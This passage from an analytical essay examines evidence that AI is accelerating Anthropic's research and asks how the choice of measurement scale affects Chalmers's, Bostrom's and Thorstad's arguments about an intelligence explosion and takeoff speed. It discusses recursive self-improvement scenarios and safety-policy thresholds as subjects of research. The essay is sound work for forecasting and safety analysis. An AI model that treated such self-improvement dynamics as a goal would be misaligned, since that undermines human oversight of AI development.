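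If every AECI point represents the same amount of progress, the factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. A moderate departure from equal steps would remove the speedup. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the new trend as about 29 points a year, which makes the old one about 15. At those rates, Anthropic's models gained about 24 points in the earlier period of 19 months and 29 points in the year after it. If each point represented 2.5 percent less progress than the point below it, the average speeds in the two periods would be equal. A point at the top of the range would then represent about a quarter as much progress as a point at the bottom, which is a large difference but not an absurd one.

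Even on that scale, progress would slow gradually, jump to 1.9 times its speed in October 2025, and then slow again. As with the break in OpenAI's loss curve, no smooth rescaling can remove that jump. The case for a speed-up is therefore much stronger if the data show a sharp break rather than a gradual bend.

The data don't determine the shape of the speed-up very well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's larger family of models, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and including them raises the estimated speed-up factor from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. dprkay guesses that the factor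 was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had earlier told the public, in an August report, that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of 2. It is meaningless as a measurement, since the AECI estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's choices of analysis.

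A steady trend on another company's internal index would not contradict METR's finding. The two companies might have progressed differently, or one index might be a nonlinear rescaling of the other, in which case the same gradual change could look steady on one and accelerating on the other.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably influenced the start of the speed-up in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

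Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence to avoid helping other developers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the speed of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted parts. The calculation starts from effective compute, the product of training compute and the savings from better methods. Let s be the share of its growth, counted in doublings, that comes from training compute. If total growth doubles from 1 to 2 and the contribution of training compute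 stays at s, the contribution of better methods has to rise from 1 − s to 2 − s. That is an increase by a factor of

(2 − s)/(1 − s),

which is 2.5 if s is one third and 3 if s is one half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, progress speeds up by the square root of the speed-up in work. Progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast then requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10, because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

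The rough agreement between 10 and 12 shows that the explanation is possible, but it is only weak evidence for the explanation. Self-reports can be far off, and the calculation assumes that a doubled AECI slope means effective compute is doubling twice as often. That would follow if each AECI point represented the same proportional increase in effective compute, which is also an assumption.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

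(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. With these exponents, if both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain in logarithms, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. One could reply that AI still caused the rest indirectly if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster. The dispute is then partly about what "due to AI" means.

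The researchers at Anthropic also disagree. METR quotes eleven of them, and dprkay counts two who mention hiring, one of whom calls it the biggest factor. Another prefers a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

### Did the tests change instead?

Lewis suspects that the ECI's 2024 speed-up comes partly from newer benchmarks, which separate models more sharply and favour reasoning models. A similar change of tests could also have raised the measured growth rate of the time horizon.

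METR's older set of tasks combines short, single actions with longer pieces of software work. The longer tasks should separate models more sharply because they require many actions in a row. If a model's chance of getting one action right rises from 90 to 95 percent, its chance of getting ten in a row right rises from 35 to 60 percent. Steady improvement could therefore look slow while models are working through the short tasks and fast when they reach the longer ones. Lewis finds that the trend in scores bends near the point where the tasks change from single actions to longer work.

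Lewis's idea also fits the other two metrics in Epoch AI's study. WeirdML V2, which shows no speed-up, is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, so nothing changes partway along its scale. The mathematics index includes one older benchmark with a shallower slope than the newer ones, and Lewis thinks the index's bend may be smaller than the ECI's. If Lewis is right, the time horizon and the ECI don't independently confirm each other, because the same change in testing caused the bend in both.

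This explanation is clever, but Lewis admits that the evidence also fits a real speed-up. Newer benchmarks may have steeper slopes, which the ECI's model corrects for properly. Older benchmarks may also seem to have shallow slopes because most of the models tested on them are recent and score near the ceiling.

The flat region in Fithian's curve, between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, is some evidence against Lewis, because progress through that range should look unusually fast. GPT-4 was already in that range in 2023, and o3 was well past it by April 2025. Correcting for the flat region therefore shrinks the earlier gains more than the later ones, which makes recent progress look relatively faster. But Fithian's curve doesn't test the other half of Lewis's explanation, that the benchmarks in the ECI have shifted towards reasoning.

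### One speed-up per company

Another reading accepts both speed-ups but attributes them to the same cause. Replying to METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that the industry's 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's. The slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled and then held steady, while Anthropic's trend showed no break at the time. Anthropic's break came in late 2025, was about the same size, and is visible in its public models. On this reading, each company sped up once, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning began to produce gains. AI help with research would not be needed to explain the second break, since hardly anyone used it to explain the first.

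This could also help explain why METR's estimate is lower for all developers than for Anthropic. Suppose OpenAI's models gain 7 points a year until late 2024 and 14 afterwards, while Anthropic's gain 8 until late 2025 and 16 afterwards. Each company's pace doubles, but when Anthropic takes the lead from OpenAI, the pace of the best models rises only from 14 points a year to 16. A similar change of leader makes the growth of total AI revenue hard to interpret.

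Epoch AI's table shows when each company first released a model at or above a given level, which allows a check that doesn't depend on how the ECI spaces its points.

| ECI level | OpenAI | Anthropic | Who was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | March 2023 | February 2024 | OpenAI, by almost 12 months |
| 130 | September 2024 | June 2024 | Anthropic, by 3 months |
| 145 | April 2025 | September 2025 | OpenAI, by 5 months |

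OpenAI took 18 months to go from 125 to 130 on the ECI, while Anthropic took 4. From 130 to 145, OpenAI took 7 months and Anthropic took 15. OpenAI therefore went from slower than Anthropic to faster, and no relabelling of the ECI can change that. The same reversal appears if 130 is replaced with any level from 126 to 134.

The reversal counts against one version of Lewis's explanation. If the ECI merely stretched its scale above a certain level, both companies' trends would bend at that level and their relative speeds would stay the same. The reversal doesn't count against the version in which newer benchmarks favour reasoning models, because OpenAI released reasoning models first. The early scores are uncertain enough to move some of these dates, and the comparison can't show whether OpenAI sped up or Anthropic slowed down.

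nostalgebraist's account has a problem with timing. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before METR dates the speed-up. Anthropic may have needed that long to scale up its reinforcement learning, but nobody outside the company can check. METR also saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The two accounts do make different predictions. If each company gets a single boost, Anthropic's new trend should stay straight. If AI is increasingly speeding up research, the trend should keep getting steeper, though a gradual steepening would again depend on the scale.

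### Which findings need equal steps?

A company passes each new level only once, so any claim that it has sped up compares two different stretches of progress and depends on their sizes. A sharp break is a partial exception, because the stretches just before and after it are next to each other on the scale.

| Finding | Does it need equal steps? |
|---|---|
| The best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 | yes |
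| Progress on WeirdML V2 was steady | yes |
| Anthropic made two years' worth of earlier progress in one year | yes |
| A trend broke sharply on a certain date | no, but the scale must have no bend of its own at that level |
| OpenAI went from slower than Anthropic to faster | no |
| One company overtook another, or leads it by a certain number of months | no |

Outsiders could check whether Anthropic has sped up relative to a rival by testing both companies' best models on the same benchmarks. Suppose the two were equally fast before October 2025, and only Anthropic has since doubled its speed. Progress that now takes Anthropic six months would take the rival twelve, so the rival would lose six months to Anthropic each time the two covered that distance, even if the steps on the benchmark's scale were unequal. The test would have to include unreleased models or use the dates when models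 finished training, because a company that delays its releases would otherwise appear to have slowed down.

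## What the scale problem does to arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Measurements show at most how fast AI has improved so far. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion also needs an argument about what happens once machines design their own successors. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom have given the best-known arguments for an explosion, and Thorstad has replied to both. All three rely at some point on amounts of intelligence, so they need a scale that gives those amounts a meaning.

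### Chalmers and proportionate returns

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turns Good's reasoning into explicit premises. The crucial one is a "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Let G be a designer's intelligence and h(G) the intelligence of the best machine it could design. For any two designers with G₂ above G₁, the thesis is that

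h(G₂)/h(G₁) ≥ G₂/G₁.

Suppose people score 100 and can design a machine that scores 110. The machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, so it can design one that scores at least 121, and so on. After 49 generations the score is more than a hundred times the human level, which Chalmers gives as an example of a threshold for superintelligence.

| Premise | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
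| Machines will become more intelligent than any person | ordinal |
| A more intelligent designer can design a more intelligent machine | ordinal |
| The gain in design ability is at least proportionate | log-interval |
| A machine with a hundred times human intelligence is superintelligent | ratio |

An interval scale isn't enough for the proportionality thesis. Suppose every designer can produce a machine at most 10 percent more intelligent than itself, so the scores run 100, 110, 121, 133. Subtracting 50 from each, which an interval scale allows, gives 50, 60, 71, 83. The machine at 60 is now 20 percent more intelligent than the designer at 50, but the best machine it can design is only 18 percent more intelligent than the best the other can design, so the thesis fails. Raising all the scores to a power would not affect whether the thesis holds, because it changes both sides of the inequality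 in the same way. The hundredfold threshold, however, needs a ratio scale.

Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled, perhaps logarithmic, measure. If each machine designs one twice as intelligent as itself, their scores might be 2, 4, 8 and 16. The base-2 logarithms of those scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the gains shrink from 100 percent to 50 and then 33. The same machines therefore show diminishing rather than proportionate returns on the logarithmic scale.

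Some diminishing returns do stop an explosion. In Chalmers's example, a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Starting from 100, the scores are 110, 115.5 and 118.4, and they never pass 121.4. If superintelligence starts at 150, this chain of designers never reaches it, and relabelling the scale can't change that because it preserves the order of the scores.

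Relabelling can hide the ceiling, though. If we give the same machines the scores 100, 110, 121, 133 and so on, returns look proportionate and the scores rise without limit. But the new scale has no finite score for a machine that scored 150 on the old one. The proportionality thesis therefore implies superintelligence only if the scale gives superintelligence a finite score.

Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones. This restriction is sensible, but it means that the evidence for the thesis has to come from intuition too. Chalmers gives the example of Alan Turing, who was only a little better at design than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds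 that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but worse at design. He also argues that the difference in design ability may not have been small, since Turing's achievements are evidence that it was large. This last disagreement can't be settled without a scale, because Chalmers is judging the gap between the people and Thorstad is judging it by what they made.

### Bostrom's equation on three scales

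Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the argument in an equation:

I' = O/R.

Here I is intelligence, and O is optimization power, the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. R is recalcitrance, the amount of effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. The size of a unit depends on the scale, and so does recalcitrance. If J = f(I) is a new scale, the chain rule gives

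J' = f'(I)·O/R = O / (R/f'(I)).

Changing the scale from I to f(I) therefore divides recalcitrance by f'(I). Constant recalcitrance stays constant only if f' is constant, so the claim that recalcitrance is constant needs at least an interval scale. Labeling each level of intelligence with the total effort needed to reach it always makes recalcitrance constant.

Suppose recalcitrance is constant at k and the AI supplies all the optimization power, in proportion to its intelligence I. Then I' = I/k, so intelligence grows exponentially. If the same AI is scored by ln I instead, its score grows linearly, and recalcitrance becomes kI, which rises exponentially with the score.

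Bostrom's faster model, which reaches infinity at 18 months, assumes that recalcitrance is 1/I. Before the AI helps, a constant outside effort c doubles its intelligence every 18 months. The clock starts when the AI contributes as much as everyone else combined, so that I = c. From then on

I' = (c + I)·I, which gives I = c·u/(2 − u), where u = 2^(t/18) and t is in months.

Intelligence has doubled by month 7.5, when u is 4/3, and becomes infinite at month 18, when u is 2. The table shows this same history on three scales.

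| | Intelligence, relative to month 0 | Its base-2 logarithm | AI's share of all optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Month 6 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 63% |
| Month 12 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 79% |
| Month 17 | 25 | 4.7 | 96% |
| Month 18 | infinite | infinite | 100% |
| Recalcitrance | falls | constant | rises |

The right-hand column is I/(c + I), which equals u/2. It grows steadily by about 4 percent a month and ends at an unremarkable 100 percent.

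Thorstad calls rapidly falling recalcitrance a surprising assumption that needs justification. On the logarithmic scale, the same assumption becomes constant recalcitrance, which sounds modest. The explosion comes from assuming both that every doubling of I takes the same effort and that every doubling also doubles the effort the AI supplies.

Ord explains that a change of scale can remove the infinity only if the new measure has a ceiling, which lets it stay finite while the old one reaches infinity. If two measures can only grow without limit together, as a quantity and its logarithm do, either both reach infinity at a finite date or neither does. Physicists had a similar problem with Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained infinities at the centre and at the event horizon. They took decades to establish that the one at the horizon, unlike the one at the centre,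 came from the choice of coordinates.

Changing the scale doesn't change when the AI in Bostrom's model reaches a given level of intelligence. The AI passes a certain level after 7.5 months, and by month 18 it has passed every level with a finite score on Bostrom's scale. Calling the level it passes at 7.5 months "twice as intelligent" requires a ratio scale. How impressive it is to pass every finite score by month 18 depends on which machines have finite scores.

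Optimization power needs its own measure. The forum post *What is optimization power, formally?* argues that Bostrom's equation is a tautology because he defines optimization power only through recalcitrance and the rate of change. We could measure effort in hours of an average researcher's work, which have a ratio scale, but we would still have to decide how many of those hours an hour of a machine's work is worth. Bostrom's model assumes that this number is proportional to I.

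### What Moore's law can support

Bostrom justifies the assumption of falling recalcitrance with Moore's law. If roughly constant effort doubled chip capacity every 18 months, recalcitrance must have fallen as 1/I. Thorstad objects that chip capacity isn't intelligence and that the effort wasn't constant. The research effort needed to double chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

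The point about effort is strong because it compares transistors with research and doesn't require a scale of intelligence. It shows that Bostrom misread the history, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. At one doubling every two years, an eighteenfold rise in effort means each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If computers do the research, and doubling their capacity doubles the effort they supply, each doubling takes 57 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the infinite series of doublings takes 4.7 years in total.

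Real chips would hit physical limits long before that, and factories take time to build, as Thorstad also argues. But the example illustrates how progress can accelerate even though each doubling is harder than the last, as long as the AI's research output grows faster than the difficulty. A commenter makes this point in a reply to *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper.

### Exponential computing, linear gains

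Thorstad's other main argument about growth is that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. Besides the chess and Go results, Thorstad cites protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential growth in computing power has also produced at best linear gains. Thorstad concludes that if intelligence grows "sublinearly" in computing capacity, it can grow exponentially only if capacity grows faster than exponentially.

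That conclusion doesn't follow from sublinearity alone. If intelligence were proportional to the square root of computing capacity, it would grow sublinearly with capacity, but doubling capacity every two years would still double intelligence every four. Thorstad needs the stronger premise that intelligence rises only with the logarithm of capacity, and whether it does depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithms of playing strength, which has grown exponentially.

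The computer scientist Ed Felten had used the steady rise of chess ratings to argue against an AI singularity. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he grants that any linear measure can be turned into an exponential one and back, then asks which measure is the most natural. He chooses ratings, partly because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes of equal width in rating points. A commenter objects that we can only rank players, so any numerical measure is arbitrary.

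Felten accepts that this is arguably right for chess but says that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images. An error rate does have a true zero, but it can be restated as the number of images per error, which also seems natural and can show a different pattern of growth. If the error rate falls from 8 percent to 4, 2 and then 1, progress is slowing when measured in percentage points (improvements of 4, 2 and 1) but exponential when measured in images per error (12.5, 25, 50 and 100).

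Felten makes a better argument in the same post, that chess programs are approaching perfect play. If perfect play is a ceiling, it is a ceiling on every scale. A sceptic who could show that machine intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level would have an objection that changing the scale could not remove.

Thorstad invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to supply other metrics with consistent exponential growth, and says nobody has supplied a plausible one. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate, since it has doubled every few months. But its exponential growth may come from the way human working time rises with task difficulty, so the dispute would then be about whether the horizon is the right scale.

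### Are computers 33 million times more intelligent?

The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad points out that if intelligence were proportional to hardware capacity, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period, and expects many readers to find this implausible.

It is implausible, and it's a good reason not to equate intelligence with transistor counts. But if we measure intelligence by the base-2 logarithm of the count, it rose from 11.8 to 36.7, or 3.1-fold, which most readers would probably find implausible too. Both simple scales fail to match our intuitions, and the example doesn't establish what the right factor would be, if there is one.

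A sceptic therefore can't argue both that intelligence grew more slowly than computing power and that there is no scale on which to compare the two, because the first claim assumes such a scale. Thorstad avoids this inconsistency by granting that general intelligence is a coherent concept. But the sublinearity argument then needs the same defence of a particular scale that Thorstad asks of proponents of an intelligence explosion.

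### What makes the claim extraordinary?

Thorstad also argues that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is implausible before looking at the evidence, and that it therefore requires extraordinary evidence. Thorstad thinks we should give the hypothesis little credence until its defenders supply many excellent reasons for it.

One can't assign a probability to "intelligence will grow exponentially" without knowing the scale. If machines keep improving, a scale can be built from the dates on which they reach each level so that growth is exponential by construction, and exponential growth on that scale would be unremarkable. The rarity of sustained exponential growth among populations and other things that people count doesn't settle the probability either. When a population grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and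 nobody has established whether intelligence scores are more like the population or its logarithm.

The burden of proof still applies if it is based on the predicted outcome instead of the growth curve. Suppose someone predicts that machines will run the world economy without human help within two years of the first AI that can replace human AI researchers. That claim is startling however intelligence is measured, so it needs strong evidence. Thorstad's version of the hypothesis also ends with an outcome, a discontinuity in human history.

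In the comments on *Summary*, a critic replies that even this isn't so extraordinary, because the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically over the long run, but admits that this wouldn't establish a singularity in intelligence. Another commenter asks why growth must be "sustained" when a few days of explosion might be enough. A defender of the paper replies that a short burst would produce something like the population growth of 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a discontinuity. The commenter is using "sustained" to describe how long growth lasts, while the defender is using it to describe the total amount of growth. A prediction that named a level and a date would avoid the confusion.

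### Who has to supply the scale?

A sceptic can reply that whoever asserts the growth must supply the scale. Thorstad asks defenders of a 33-million-fold increase in intelligence to clarify the notion of intelligence they are using. Thorstad also asks them to explain why this kind of intelligence would bring proportional gains in design ability, and why a machine several orders of magnitude above the human level would have "godlike powers".

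This demand is reasonable but harder to meet than it looks, because a defender has to use the same scale for the growth rate and for its consequences. On the transistor scale, growth has certainly been exponential. But a thousandfold gain on that scale is only ten doublings, and computers made such a gain between the early 1970s and the early 1990s without acquiring anything like godlike powers. Nobody has shown that growth has been exponential on a scale where a thousandfold gain would bring such powers.

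Defenders can reply that a claim about outcomes needs no scale. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom for treating intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single well-defined value. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, defends Bostrom in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It answers that Bostrom calls the equations "intended for illustration only" and says that one could represent an AI's abilities in many dimensions instead. On this view, the important question is whether and how soon machines will gain the power to shape the future.

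Speed gives the clearest example of an argument that doesn't depend on the choice of scale. MIRI imagines AI scientists whose only advantage over people is that they think a million times faster. They could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour, although they might have to wait for someone to build a particle accelerator. Ord makes the same point with a smaller number. If self-improvement merely sped up the human-only trajectory from A(t) to A(10t), each year would bring a decade of progress, with many of the dangers of an explosion. This holds under any relabelling f of the scale, and for a curve of any shape, because f(A(10t)) is f(A(t)) run ten times as fast.

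The reply defends the conclusion better than the reasons behind it. MIRI lists five questions it considers central to Bostrom's view. One is whether improvements will accelerate, which has no definite answer without a scale. Another is whether decades, months or hours will separate the AI's first self-reinforcing improvements from superintelligence. Given a description of superintelligence, answering that question only requires measuring time. But Bostrom's figure of 18 months came from the equation, and if the equation is only an illustration, it gives no reason to expect months instead of decades.

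Chalmers's "speed explosion", which goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, shows what a better-supported mechanism could look like. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of their own hardware with every two years of work, as they experience it. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and all of them together take four years. Processing speed has a ratio scale, so one can check the assumption against real chips, and the eighteenfold rise in research effort counts directly against it. Chalmers adds that each machine might also be 10 percent more intelligent than the last, but the four-year total doesn't depend on that number.

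## Stating the hypothesis without a scale of intelligence

Processing speed can be measured on a ratio scale, so an argument about it doesn't need a score for intelligence. Several authors have restated the singularity hypothesis, or its main steps, in terms of quantities like speed. Each restatement loses something from the original, and some still rely on a scale of capability.

### A capacity that amplifies itself

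Chalmers points out that the argument works for any capacity that amplifies itself, whether or not that capacity is intelligence. A capacity amplifies itself if an increase in it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with more of it. If such a capacity correlates with the ones we care about, they should rise too.

"Proportionate" still requires a log-interval scale, but we can now pick a capacity that has one, such as processing speed. The difficulty is now in how that capacity correlates with the ones we care about. Suppose the self-amplifying capacity doubles with every generation of machines, and we care about how many of a hundred open problems in biology a machine can solve. The count might go 10, 20, 40, 80, or 10, 15, 17, 18 and never reach 20. Both series rise every time the first capacity does. The explosion is equally real in both cases, but in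 the second it hardly matters for biology.

So in this version, explosive growth in one capacity no longer implies explosive growth in the others. "Orders of magnitude more intelligent" becomes "orders of magnitude faster", or the equivalent for whichever capacity is meant.

### Milestones and dates

Another approach names two achievements and predicts the time between them, such as the months from the automation of AI research to the first AI that outperforms every human expert. This requires only that the achievements can be ordered and dated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a milestone that could serve as the starting point: the company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what those employees cost.

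A short time between the milestones is evidence of an explosion only if the second requires much more progress than the first. Replacing every researcher at a leading company may take a machine that is already better than people at nearly everything. The second milestone would then follow soon after the first, even if progress were slow. We can call six months fast only if we have some idea of how long the same progress would otherwise have taken.

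The second milestone also depends on the machine's weakest skill. Two forecasters could agree about every future model, yet one could predict a gap of three months between the milestones and the other six years, because the first counts only people who work at a desk as experts and the second also counts surgeons. The prediction also doesn't cover progress after the second milestone, which a machine passes whether it is slightly better than all experts or far better.

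### Counting researchers

Some of Thorstad's critics accept that "intelligence" is too vague to support a tight argument, but think the best arguments don't need the concept. If investment in AI research lowers the price of a researcher-year of work fast enough, the amount of research could grow hyperbolically. Machines might then do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people, which may be enough for practical purposes whether or not any single machine is orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person.

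This is probably the strongest restatement, but research labour has a definite growth rate only once someone decides how many hours of human work equal one hour of machine work.

That exchange rate varies from task to task. Suppose an AI can write a program in one hour that would take a researcher twenty, but both need an hour to choose the next experiment equally well. An hour of the AI's work is then worth twenty human hours on the first task and one on the second, and the average depends on the mix of tasks. That mix will change once programs take less time to write, so statisticians have the same problem with the prices in GDP.

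It also matters whether the extra labour comes from more workers or faster ones. Cotra notes that a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person, and therefore describes a tenfold speed-up as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

Machine work can't be converted into hours of human labour if no number of people could do it. If a thousand average physicists would never have found general relativity, no finite number of hours of their labour would match the work of a machine that found something comparable. So although counting labour works well for machines that do more of what people do, it is a poor measure of machines that do something better, which is the case "more intelligent" was supposed to describe.

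### How fast output doubles

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Suppose annual economic growth starts at 3 percent and the rate then doubles every year, to 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 percent. Output grows by a factor of about 2.2 over the four years from 6 to 48 percent, and it has not yet doubled in a single year, so the takeoff is slow. If the growth rate instead quadruples every year, from 3 percent to 12, 48 and 192, output more than doubles in the last year after growing by a factor of only about 1.8 over the previous four, so the takeoff is fast.

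Output can be measured on a ratio scale, although the choice of prices is a problem. The definition suits Christiano's question, which was whether AI will transform the economy gradually enough for people to see it coming. But it doesn't measure how fast the machines themselves improve, since human bottlenecks or new goods can hold output back while AI improves at any speed.

### Years of progress in one year

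Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, measure a software intelligence explosion in years of earlier progress. In 2025 they estimated a probability of about 60 percent that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten.

Years look like a safe unit, but it depends on what one compares. Suppose AI took 24 months to get from level 1 to level 2, and then, with AI helping the researchers, 12 months to get from level 2 to level 3. Progress was twice as fast only if the two stretches are equally long, which takes at least an interval scale. We could instead ask how long the *same* stretch, from level 2 to level 3, would have taken without AI's help:

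speed-up = (months from a to b without AI help) / (months from a to b with it).

This ratio compares times over one stretch, so it is the same on every scale. The table shows how far it can differ from the historical comparison, which gives a factor of two in every row if the stretches are equal.

| Months from level 2 to 3 without AI help | Same-stretch speed-up | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
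| 36 | 3 | good ideas had become harder to find |
| 24 | 2 | nothing else had changed |
| 15 | 1.25 | the company had bought much more computing power |

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, uses the second kind of comparison. It counts research as 50 percent faster if a company makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

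The same-stretch ratio still requires a way to order models. Without AI's help, a company might have built models that were better with images and worse at code, and someone would have to decide when those models would have matched the real ones. The ratio also requires deciding what else stays fixed. A company without AI might have hired more people, and one with faster researchers might buy them more computing power, which is partly what Tadepalli's dispute with METR is about.

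### Estimating what would have happened without AI

Nobody can rerun a year of research without AI, but there is evidence about parts of the answer. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. (The conclusions are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them.)

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest model, research output is

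(code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5,

so eight times the code and the same amount of other work give √8, or 2.83 times the output. Although this looks like a claim about amounts of research, it is really a comparison of times. Output in the model is proportional to hours worked, so 2.83 means that a researcher with AI does in one hour what used to take 2.83 hours.

Kwa finds that the answer hardly depends on how well code can make up for a shortage of other work.

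| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

With a low elasticity, researchers respond to faster coding by moving to other work. Coding must then become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code, and the hours it frees are very valuable. With a high elasticity, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up produces the same amount. The two effects nearly cancel here because eight happens to be close to e², about 7.4.

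The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa estimates a speed-up of 2.3 to 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than critical code. AI-written code may also be longer. In an early 2025 METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although that estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for this cuts the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the speed-up to between 1.8 and 2.1. Some of the new code is also barely useful. A reader who replied to Kwa described testing more product ideas more quickly but finding good ones about as often as before. But if AI makes the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5.

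Speeding up researchers speeds up the company's progress by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses the same exponents as Tadepalli, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With these, researchers who work 2.83 times as fast make progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress takes a researcher speed-up of about 3.5. The formula compares two speeds at the same level of capability, so relabelling the capability scale doesn't affect it. The exponents can also be estimated without a scale, by asking how much longer a team would take to make the same progress with half its computers. Estimating them from historical trends would require the scale again.

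*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists other evidence that companies could collect, including trials that compare people working with and without AI, staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and capital's share of research spending. It recommends combining these because no single one tracks automation perfectly.

Trials would be the most direct evidence, but they are getting harder to run. Kwa reports that developers now want to use AI so much that METR couldn't run a randomised trial. Surveys are easier but much less reliable. In METR's earlier trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small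 and the questions were too coarse. According to Brinsa, the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

### The factor of two in safety policies

These distinctions matter in practice because AI companies have written growth rates into their safety policies. Besides the milestone about replacing its researchers, Anthropic's threshold can be met if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, and if it is plausible that the automation of research is a substantial cause. The rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

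Anthropic defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as in two years at the baseline. If the baseline is the progress Anthropic would expect without AI, one can ask whether the company's models have reached in one year the level they would otherwise have reached in two. A historical baseline requires a way to tell whether amounts of progress from different starting levels are equal, because Anthropic's models were at a different level in the earlier period.

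Anthropic gives an example in effective compute: if a baseline year brings a ninefold increase, doubled progress means an 81-fold increase (nine times nine), not an 18-fold one. A different reference method could turn the ninefold increase into a 14-fold one and the 81-fold increase into one of about 195 times, which is the square of the unrounded 14-fold figure. Progress still doubles under either method, as long as both follow scaling laws of the same form.

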